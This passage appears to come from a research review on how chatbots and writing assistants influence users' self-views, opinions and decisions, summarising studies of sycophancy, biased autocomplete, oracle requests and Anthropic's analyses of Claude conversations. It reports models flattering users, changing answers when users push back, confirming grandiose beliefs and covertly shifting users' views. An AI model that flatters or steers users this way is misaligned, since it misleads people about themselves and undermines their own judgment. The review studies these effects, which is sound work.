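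To apply this to self-knowledge, suppose that someone thinks it 60% likely that they are a patient person. Their chatbot helps them recall three occasions on which they were patient, each twice as likely to come up if they really are patient. If they treat the three as independent evidence, their confidence should rise to 92%. But if the chatbot would have steered anyone who raised the subject towards three such occasions, the examples carry no information, and they should stay at 60%. All three memories are real, so nothing in the conversation would strike them as false. (The percentages are invented, and the experiment itself concerned only numbers.)

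In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), chatting with a baseline model moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings. A more sycophantic version raised their certainty by about 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. How much a chatbot reinforces someone's view of themselves may therefore depend a good deal on the model.

Many users notice flattery, at least as an irritating habit. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, quotes one who wrote, "I scream inside after every response". But only about 0.26% of users raised concerns that sycophancy might inflate or distort how people see themselves. This is weak evidence that the rest were unaware of the risk, since people complaining about a product tend to write about what annoys them. But people can find the praise tiresome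 and still be influenced by it.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence people without addressing them, just by suggesting what they might type next. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The model's slant appeared in their posts, and then in their answers to an attitude survey.

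*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, covered other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

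In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and explained it to others immediately afterwards, but neither the warning nor the explanation reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that this was a surprise because similar warnings had protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

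At least two things could explain why the warnings failed. People may have known that the assistant was biased but been unable to tell which of their thoughts had come from it. Or they may have thought its arguments were good, so learning about the bias gave them little reason to change their minds back. The arguments are unlikely to be the full explanation, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues also showed some people similar suggestions as ordinary text, and this influenced them less than the live assistant did.

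Something about writing with the suggestions therefore seems to matter. A possible explanation is Bem's self-perception theory, under which people who see an argument in their own post may conclude that they believe it. The theory would apply at least as well to a diary entry or a dating profile. If someone types "I'm the kind of person who" and presses a key to accept the assistant's suggestion, "puts family first", the whole sentence looks like their own words.

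However, these experiments measured opinions about society, and people may know too much about themselves for a suggested phrase to have the same effect. A person who hasn't called their parents in months might delete a phrase that implies otherwise. The effect is more likely when the suggestion is flattering and nothing obvious contradicts it.

### Crediting one's own reflection

Some changes are easy to trace to an AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They switched on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. People who switched after a disagreement had seen it and chosen to change their answer. A change is harder to trace in a conversation about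 what someone is grateful for, because they never see a disagreement and decide whether to switch.

People who later find that they think of themselves as warmer have to work out why, and "I've been thinking about my life" is a more natural explanation than "the chatbot was warm". Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that people would give the more natural explanation whether or not it was true. But none of the studies of chatbots and writing assistants described here compared people's explanations for a change in their self-description with its actual cause, so there is little direct evidence that users attribute changes to themselves that a chatbot produced.

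Users who credit their own reflection for a change in how they see themselves may be right. A chatbot that asks good questions can prompt reflection, and the user who answers them has done most of the thinking. To find out how often people take too much credit, researchers could have some participants discuss their lives with a chatbot while others write about the same questions alone. If the chatbot group's self-ratings changed more, but both groups gave their own reflection equal credit, the chatbot users would be overlooking the chatbot's contribution.

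## How often people ask AI systems to interpret them, and whether they know it

Researchers arranged for most people in these experiments to receive an AI's view of them. Outside the laboratory, many users ask for one, with questions such as "Why do I keep procrastinating?" or "Am I being unreasonable?" Researchers have counted such questions in large collections of real conversations, and one team also checked whether people know how often they ask them.

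### Eight kinds of request

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of bringing a personal question to a chatbot. Users can make an oracle request, which asks the model to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or wording, or they can ask for information or help and work out the rest alone. The researchers applied this distinction to four tasks, giving eight roles for the model.

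| Task | Oracle role and example | Alternative role and example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep procrastinating?" | Contextualizer: "List common reasons for procrastination" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
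| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it" | Editor: "Can you make my email more concise" |

The researchers left out messages in which people only described their feelings, because the text doesn't show whether the person wanted an interpretation. The Interpreter role is broader than its example in the table because it also covers questions about other people, such as whether a text message means that someone is upset. The researchers don't report how many of the questions were about the user.

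Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that scored people's values in the Day study, assigned each message to one of the eight roles or to none. To check its labels, two people independently labelled 219 messages, and each agreed with Gemini on roughly three quarters of them. Agreement was lower for interpretation requests. Of the 30 messages Gemini put in this category, one person agreed on 9 and the other on 14. Gemini seemed to choose this label based on a message's topic. For example, it labelled "Do you think our relationship will be better" a request for interpretation, but both people labelled it a request for a judgment.

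The broader split between oracle requests and all other messages is more reliable. Gemini labelled 120 of the messages as oracle requests, and each person agreed with 94 of those labels.

### Most people ask directly

Cheng and colleagues first applied the classifier to two public datasets. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and ThoughtTrace contains conversations that 1,058 people had with various models in 2026. Even after they filtered out WildChat prompts with nothing personal in them, only 18% of the remaining 60,376 fitted one of the eight roles. In ThoughtTrace, 38% of 8,526 prompts did.

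In both datasets, more than 90% of people's requests were oracle requests when they wanted to understand themselves or others, or wanted a judgment. When they were choosing what to do, the figure was about 45%. In ThoughtTrace, men made oracle requests more often than women, and people aged 34 or under made them more often than older people.

The 90% figure partly reflects how people phrase questions. Someone who wonders why they procrastinate will naturally type "Why do I keep procrastinating?", even if they only want a list of common reasons. The alternative wording is so unusual that the validation sample, which was meant to have 30 messages for each role, had only three for Contextualizer. Asking a direct question about themselves or others doesn't mean people treat the answer as settled.

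### More requests from the same people

To follow individuals over time, the researchers asked people to upload their entire ChatGPT or Claude histories to a tool that ran the classifier. Fifty-two people in the United States uploaded 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Of these, 30,645 fitted one of the eight roles. All the donors regularly used a chatbot for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations, so their histories are a poor guide to how often the average user asks such questions.

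Interpretation requests grew as a share of each person's personal messages, with an odds ratio of 1.76 per year. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't:

odds = share / (1 − share)

At an odds ratio of 1.76, interpretation requests that made up 10% of someone's personal messages would make up about 16% a year later. For oracle requests of all kinds, the odds ratio was 1.40. Requests for the model to act as a strategist became less common.

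These estimates compare each donor with their own earlier messages, so the arrival of new users can't explain the rise. But oracle requests did not clearly grow as a share of all messages (odds ratio 1.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance), partly because people asked chatbots to write for them less often. Excluding the writing roles, that share grew (odds ratio 1.30). The number of oracle requests per person more than doubled each year, mostly because people used chatbots much more for everything.

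The classifier's errors make the rise in interpretation requests less certain. A constant error rate would leave the trend intact, but if donors talked about relationships more over time, Gemini's mislabelling would have increased. The chatbots also changed over those years, and people may have asked for more interpretations because the answers improved.

Convenience was the most common reason donors gave for taking personal questions to a chatbot. Of the 52 donors, 81% said it was available when they needed it, 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% said it felt less judgmental. In an experiment, the same researchers found that people made more oracle requests to a partner labelled as an AI than to one labelled as human.

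### What the donors thought they asked for

Before uploading anything, donors ranked the roles in which they had used AI over the previous six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers.

Donors' mistakes mostly made them look more independent than their messages did. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. When donors put a non-oracle role in their top three, it was actually among their three least common uses 40% of the time, compared with 12% for oracle roles. As a group, they ranked deliberation second, but it came second to last in their messages.

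Some of this gap may come from the wording of the survey, which described the Deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment". Someone who looked up mortgage rates before deciding whether to move could reasonably choose that description, but the classifier would treat that question as factual and assign it no role. "Decide what I should do" is also less flattering to admit to than "Help me think through possible options or next steps". The researchers avoided suggesting that any kind of use was harmful, but donors may still have preferred to look thoughtful.

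In written comments on their results, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise, which suggests that many hadn't known how often they asked for verdicts. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" The study did not test whether people also fail to notice when a verdict has changed their mind.

### An AI's report on its users

The tool showed donors charts that divided their messages into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", with examples from their own chats. In their comments, 51 of the 52 donors accepted the analysis as accurate. Before uploading their chats, 40 donors had failed to name their most frequent role, so at least 39 of them accepted an analysis that contradicted their earlier answer.

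Cheng and colleagues cite donors' agreement with the report when they discuss whether misunderstood wording could explain the gap. This agreement is good evidence that the donors had misremembered if they endorsed the report because it was right. But they may have endorsed it because an AI had produced it, in which case their agreement is weak evidence about who was right. Much like P6, the donors were reading a model's analysis of them beside their own earlier answer.

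There are good reasons to think the report was at least roughly right. People are bad at keeping count of how often they ask a certain kind of question, but a patient person could check the number by hand in their messages, which nobody can do for the importance of national security. The examples also let donors dispute Gemini's reading if it was wrong.

Yet donors had sent an average of about 2,700 messages each and saw only a few of them, so they had to trust the totals. The validation sample suggests that more than half of the messages Gemini labeled as interpretation requests were something else, but almost no donors objected. They may have been judging the broader division, which was more accurate. They may also have found the report convincing because it quoted them.

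Giving donors false feedback would help to separate accuracy from deference here too. If nearly all of them also accepted charts with the two proportions reversed, the 51 endorsements would be weak evidence that the original charts were accurate.

The report affected some donors' plans and how they saw themselves. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they wanted to make fewer oracle requests, though the researchers did not check whether they followed through. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another attributed their results to doubting themselves a lot. But 25 of the 52 thought they were already using AI about the right amount, while 23 thought they used it too much.

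### Verdicts in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched a much larger set of conversations for signs that people were handing over their judgment. The set contained 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, Claude models classified and summarised the conversations, and the researchers worked from the results.

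The researchers define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation can't reveal someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The measure closest to self-assessment is "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users leave it to the model to make moral judgments or work out what they value. Anthropic gives the rates for each level in its summary of the study.

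| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the model's opinion on values | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks for judgments, such as "tell me if I'm a good person" | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to the model, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance" | About 1 in 2,100 |

At the moderate and severe levels, users most often asked the AI to judge someone else in their lives, and next most often to judge their own behaviour or a relationship's prospects. They asked about their own worth less often. The two levels together cover about 1 in 190 conversations, so repeated requests for a judgment of one's own worth must be rarer than that.

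The rate varies widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The other forms of disempowerment can also involve the self. Claude sometimes confirmed users' doubtful beliefs about their own identity or abilities, and in extreme cases agreed that they were prophets or divine beings.

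In one group of conversations, people came close to deferring to Claude about themselves. They asked about their spending, drug or alcohol use, dating or gaming, with questions like "am I doing the right thing". According to the summary, they often accepted its judgement that their behaviour was unhealthy or virtuous, and adopted its standards.

Claude wrote that summary and may have exaggerated. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that summaries from the company's conversation-analysis tool sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions encourage the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly. Sharma and colleagues used the same general method and noticed that their summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. Their check on the severity ratings was also lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell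 within one level of a human's, but two random ratings on a four-level scale would be that close about 63% of the time.

Early results from another study of Claude conversations are less worrying. According to Anthropic, Stanford researchers analysed about 250,000 conversations and found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of them and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. But the study covered all kinds of tasks, and people may find it easier to edit a memo than to revise Claude's judgement that they are selfish.

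### Favourable ratings and missing regrets

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users rated Claude's responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This suggests that people don't usually feel they are giving anything up when they ask a model to judge them. But some of the ratings may have been deserved, since a conversation that could mislead someone can still contain good advice. The sample also includes only people who chose to leave a rating.

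People gave below-average ratings to conversations that contained signs that the model had distorted their value judgments or actions. But those signs often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly reflect how distortion was measured. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

In the main set of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which Claude had actually distorted a user's value judgments. They don't take this as evidence that it never happened, because their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. It would not have counted P6's case, because he agreed with the model and expressed no regret.

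### Asking what to do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a narrower kind of request. A model classified about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, and labeled roughly 6% as coming from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of these, and relationships for 12%. The definition covers decisions, so "Should I take the job?" counts but "Why am I never satisfied at work?" might not. The 6% therefore doesn't measure how often people ask Claude to interpret them.

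Some of the conversations did include such requests. One person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Another wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about the texts when the user objected, and it flattered the writer excessively. Newer Claude models handled both conversations better.

Anthropic judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against something Claude said and 9% when they did not. Pushback was more common in conversations about relationships, at 21% compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. A verdict on someone's texts tells them little about the texts if it depends on whether they object. A user who gets the answer they wanted by objecting may still take it as an outside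 opinion.

### What happened after the answer

None of these records can show whether people believed what they read. Suppose two people ask a model, "Am I being unreasonable?", and both get the answer yes. One accepts this and thinks less of their own judgment for weeks. The other immediately disagrees and realises they had already made up their mind. If neither writes back, the records won't show this difference.

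The second reaction is a real possibility. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people's feelings about a coin flip's result reflect what they already wanted, which suggests that asking for a verdict can help people discover their own view. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or who people would have asked instead.

Counting requests also misses influence that nobody asked for. P6 read a description of his values because he was in a study, and the people who chatted with GPT-4o for nine minutes never saw a description of themselves. A classifier for oracle requests might find none in either set of chats.

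To connect requests with their effects, researchers would need to hear from users. Cheng and colleagues suggest asking users to review a sample of their own messages and record what they wanted and what came of it. Those accounts would have the usual weaknesses of memory and self-report, so it would also help to have users rate themselves before and after the chatbot answers.

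## When people keep their own view

In several experiments that recorded people's views before and after an AI replied, people mostly kept their initial view. P10 and P19 did the same when they rejected the model's scores for their values. Nearly all of the experiments are about decisions or political opinions, so they are indirect evidence about self-assessments.

### When a chatbot disagrees

Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Atakan Atamer and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They gave each of 482 American adults one of three imagined dilemmas with no right answer: a conflict between a partner and family, whether to forgive a partner who cheated, or whether to voice a preference that a group of friends didn't share. Participants made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. They then read an AI response that either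 agreed with their reasoning or challenged it.

Agreement from the AI made people more confident in their choice, but disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence. People the AI disagreed with were more likely to see it as machine-like and poor at understanding emotions, and they were less interested in using AI for similar conversations.

If about half the participants read each kind of response, the study would probably have detected a large average fall in confidence. A small fall is still possible, and an unchanged average could include some people who became less sure and others who became more sure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes a belief switch, in which someone abandons their first position, from a belief shift, in which they hold it with more or less conviction. The Michigan result is about belief shifts. The dilemmas were also imaginary,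 so participants lost nothing by ignoring a good objection.

People who dismiss every objection a chatbot raises can still be influenced by it. If it agrees with them most of the time, they can end up more sure of themselves than they were before.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on a decision involving real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The study had 572 participants, including those who acted as advisers.

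People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. Among people who received advice, the amount they first had in mind accounted for about 69% of the variation in what they finally gave.

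But people had little to resist, because the chatbot affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations and never challenged them outright. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers. The estimates are also imprecise. The published figures are compatible with the chatbot doing anything from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by £1, compared with no advice.

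### Opinions about policy

A chatbot that argues for one political side can move people's opinions toward that side, even when they support the opposing party. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss politics with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them that the model might be biased.

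One task covered obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction as Democrats who talked to the neutral one. Republicans who talked to the liberal model had about 2.2 times the odds of a larger shift in the liberal direction. On topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative model's effect looked bigger, with odds ratios above 4 in both parties. But the neutral model had moved people in the liberal direction on those topics, which widened the gap between the two models.

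In the other task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among four services. After consulting the conservative model, Democrats moved about 8.5% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal model moved about 8.4% the other way. Fisher and colleagues write that people shifted even more when the model shared their politics, but the largest budget changes they report came from people whose model had opposing politics.

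About 54% of the people who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, but the researchers found no sign that recognising it protected them. They also found weak evidence that, on some measures, people shifted less if they said they knew more about AI than most.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a more familiar issue, US defence spending, and found smaller effects. Its 336 participants rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for more or less spending or stayed neutral.

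Ratings rose by an average of 0.18 points with the chatbot that argued for more spending and fell by 0.44 with the one that argued for less. But they also fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one arguing for more spending raised ratings by 0.43 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The one arguing for less lowered them by only 0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

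Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which arguing for a position pushes people away from it. They count this effect in 12 of the 35 conservatives who heard the case for cuts and 32 of the 62 liberals who heard the case for an increase. The results for the neutral chatbot make both counts doubtful.

| Participants | Chatbot | Raised their rating | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
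| Conservatives | Argued for less spending | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| Conservatives | Neutral | 26% | 57% | 17% |
| Liberals | Argued for more spending | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| Liberals | Neutral | 13% | 74% | 13% |

Nine of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot also raised their rating, so the apparent backfire consists of only three more people. The 32 liberals kept the same rating while arguing with the chatbot, which is resistance but not backfire. Only seven liberals lowered their rating after hearing the case for more spending, a slightly smaller share than in the neutral group.

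The experiment is also a weak test of how people's existing values affect persuasion, because the researchers told both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism. They recruited 514 people but left 178 out of the analysis, including some who had stopped before completing the required six exchanges. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the results overstate how persuasive it was.

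### Policies and self-assessments

One liberal participant in the defence study raised their rating from 3 to 6, explaining that "a well-funded military can drive tech innovation, job creation". This person may care about jobs and innovation as much as before and have changed only a belief about how to get them. P6, by contrast, rated how important his country's security was to him. Someone could change their mind about the defence budget several times without changing that rating. They could also decide that they care less about security than they thought and still consider the budget about right.

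A chatbot may well have more information than its user about an obscure law such as covenant marriage, and 81% of people's first questions in Fisher's topic task asked what the topic was. But the chatbot's only information about a user's feelings is what the user has typed, which should make self-assessments harder to change than opinions about covenant marriage.

But people judging themselves lack some of the things that steady a political opinion. Voters can look to a party or a newspaper to remind them where they stand, but few people have ever had to defend a position on how much they value humility. The policy experiments therefore can't show whether people defer more or less when the subject is themselves. The small shift in trait ratings after chats with GPT-4o doesn't settle this either, because the chats weren't meant to persuade anyone.

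### Distrust of machines on personal matters

Before chatbots became common, researchers often found that people avoided a machine's judgment even when it was better than a person's, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, showed that people trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the same researchers explain that people expect algorithms to do badly at anything humans approach with intuition or emotion.

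This distrust could be reduced. Making a task seem more objective increased people's trust in an algorithm for it, and making the algorithm seem more emotionally humanlike increased its use for subjective tasks. Castelo and colleagues found this in four online lab studies with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000.

Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a review of this work, lists medicine and joke recommendations among the other areas where researchers have found aversion to algorithms. Yeomans and colleagues (2019) found that a recommender system was better than people's friends and family at predicting which jokes they would find funny. People still preferred human recommendations, partly because they thought they understood how a person would choose. Longoni and colleagues (2019) found that people resisted medical AI because they expected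 it to neglect what was unique about them.

A chatbot gives people less cause for either concern. It may seem easy to understand because it explains its conclusions in ordinary prose, and attentive to the individual because it can quote a user's own messages. No one has tested whether these features make people less averse to an AI's account of them.

Much of the older research compares a machine with another person, but someone reading a chatbot's account of their values has to choose between the machine's view and their own. Logg and colleagues (2019) studied that choice using estimates and forecasts. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, quotes their finding that people's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Most people would claim some expertise about themselves, which is a reason to expect them to resist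 a chatbot's account.

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people still discount a machine's answers to subjective questions. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no sign that people did so when they evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and Maier and colleagues found a strong preference for the chatbot on a question of generosity. But in *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), Babin and Chauhan report that people playing games about sharing and cooperation preferred human advice to a chatbot's and would pay more for it. In medicine, American adults choosing between AI systems gave accuracy more weight than any other feature, according to Michigan News' *The algorithm will see you now?*, though they were also more willing to choose AI when a clinician was present.

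People still hold back from a machine when the conversation turns personal. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people chatted by text using a procedure that helps strangers become close. They felt closer to AI partners than to human ones, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similar result for how much people revealed about themselves. These experiments didn't test whether people accept or reject an AI's description of them, so it is unclear whether this reserve protects them against a wrong one.

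### Asking an AI and asking a person

People may confide less in a machine but ask it for more verdicts. In a preregistered experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 Americans discuss a relationship or work decision they were unsure about with a partner labelled as an AI or as another participant. Requests for a verdict, or "oracle requests", made up 20.0% of messages to partners labelled AI and 11.1% of those to partners labelled human. About 65% of people with a partner labelled AI made at least one such request, compared with 51% of those with a partner labelled human. Most of the gap came from requests for a decision, probably because decisions were the assigned topic.

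The partner in both groups was a language model, but when the label said "human", the model had instructions to act like a participant, and its replies came after realistic delays. The partners therefore differed in behavior as well as label, and either difference could have affected what people asked. For example, people may tend to make another request when a reply reads like an assistant's but chat when it reads like a stranger's.

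To limit this problem, the researchers looked separately at each person's second message, which came after a single reply. Oracle requests made up 16.9% of second messages to an "AI" and 7.9% to a "human", so the gap appeared early, but that single reply already differed between the groups. A separate three-week study suggests that a chatbot's behaviour alone can change what people ask. Everyone in it knew they were talking to an AI, yet oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to a sycophantic chatbot and 4.4% to a balanced one. That gap is much smaller than in the label experiment, but two assistants also differ less from each other than an assistant differs from an imitation stranger.

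Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a person may also affect how hard they argue. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind but assume an AI's mind can't be changed, so they don't bother trying. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own position, so those who argue less have fewer of those reasons in mind.

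The AI label lost its advantage when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, gave them the goal of persuading it, or replaced the conversation with a one-way message. If the Michigan participants only read the AI's response and couldn't answer it, the last result may help explain why disagreement moved them so little. It also fits the finding in the title of *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). In an ordinary chat about someone's feelings, where the user can reply but may not bother to argue, an AI could have more influence than a person making the same claims.

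### Conditions that raise or lower the effect

Some of the most consistent evidence is that people are more easily swayed when they are uncertain. In a student thesis, Oleksa measured how much weight 108 people gave to a chatbot's advice on four moral dilemmas. Those who began with low confidence moved further towards the advice. This analysis was exploratory, but its result is consistent with the choice blindness experiments. Oleksa also found that a warmer chatbot had no more influence, but participants barely noticed the change in tone.

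On factual questions, such as Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who trusted AI more also deferred to it more. On personal questions, people who described AI in warmer terms before the label experiment were more likely to make an oracle request (odds ratio 1.55 for each standard deviation of warmth). But the donation experiment shows that people can trust a chatbot a great deal and still do roughly what they had planned.

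The evidence on age and stress is thinner and concerns what people ask AI for, rather than whether they change their view. The age gap in oracle requests found in ThoughtTrace was too small to be sure of among the 52 people who donated their chat histories. One donor wrote that under pressure or when facing big decisions, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me", but said this stopped when life returned to normal.

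In the table, "tested on self-assessments" means that researchers measured how people rated themselves, even if only once.

| Condition | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about one's first answer | People with low confidence gave more weight to a chatbot's advice on moral dilemmas (Oleksa) and accepted more altered political answers (Strandberg and colleagues) | Tested elsewhere |
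| Agreement with one's prior view | Agreement raised confidence in a choice about an imagined dilemma, and disagreement did not reliably lower it (Gadget) | Tested elsewhere |
| Flattery | Sycophantic chatbots raised people's belief that they were better than average (Rathje and colleagues) | Tested on self-assessments |
| Topic | Personal topics moved trait ratings towards GPT-4o's profile more than impersonal ones did, by about one point out of 100 (Li and colleagues) | Tested on self-assessments, in one small experiment |
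| Trust in AI | People with more trust followed wrong answers to puzzles more often (Shaw and Nave), but greater trust in a chatbot than in human advisers did not change donations (Maier and colleagues) | Tested elsewhere |
| Age | Younger people made more oracle requests in one dataset (Cheng and colleagues), which does not show that they defer more to the answers | Untested |
| Stress | One donor's remark (Cheng and colleagues) | Untested |

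## When revising a self-assessment is reasonable

People who always keep their own view never defer to a wrong model, but they also keep any mistakes they started with. Some revisions are plainly learning, as when P2 realised she had misread a question. To tell learning from bias in harder cases, it helps to know which self-assessments tend to be wrong and whether a model can judge a person more accurately from their messages.

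### What friends see better

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire compared how well people judge themselves with how well others judge them. Each of her 165 participants rated their own personality, and four friends and up to four strangers rated it too. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tasks she used to check the ratings. Participants took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a two-minute speech to stern-looking experimenters about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Coders watched videos of the speech for signs of anxiety, such as nervous hand movements.

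Vazire summarises the results in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, and the two were equally accurate about assertiveness and talkativeness. She attributes this to feelings being hard to see from outside, and to people having too much at stake to judge their own intelligence well. Friends and family tended to rate people too kindly, and more favourably than people rated themselves. But those they praised most did score highest on the objective measures, which wasn't true of those who praised themselves most.

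A short speech shows only a little of a person's anxiety, but it is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. In another study, Vazire and Matthias Mehl had people carry a recorder that switched on at intervals for four days. Self-ratings and ratings by people close to them predicted everyday behaviour about equally well overall, though self-ratings were better at predicting how much people argued and others' ratings were better at predicting how often they went to class.

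These results give some support to P10, who rejected the model's claim that she dreaded being shamed. Caring what others think is largely a matter of feeling, so Vazire would expect P10 to know this about herself better than an observer would. There is more reason to listen to an outsider about how creative someone is.

Vazire's tasks didn't cover values, although she writes that people usually know their own hopes, fears and preferences best. Other people know something about a person's values too. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014) found in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* that people's ratings of their own values correlated at about 0.47 to 0.50 with ratings by others who knew them well. The correlation for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) was 0.51. These correlations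 can't show who is right when a person and a friend disagree.

### Judging people from what they write

Computers could rival friends as judges of personality well before chatbots became common. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer's judgments based on the volunteers' Facebook Likes correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015) reports that the computer needed 10 Likes to outperform a work colleague and 300 to outperform a spouse. The human judges answered only 10 questions, which probably made their judgments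 less precise.

"Accurate" in that comparison means close to what the volunteers said about themselves. Every disagreement therefore counted as the computer's mistake, so the correlation isn't a reason to change a self-assessment. The study's stronger evidence for revision is that the computer's judgments predicted some life outcomes better than the self-ratings did.

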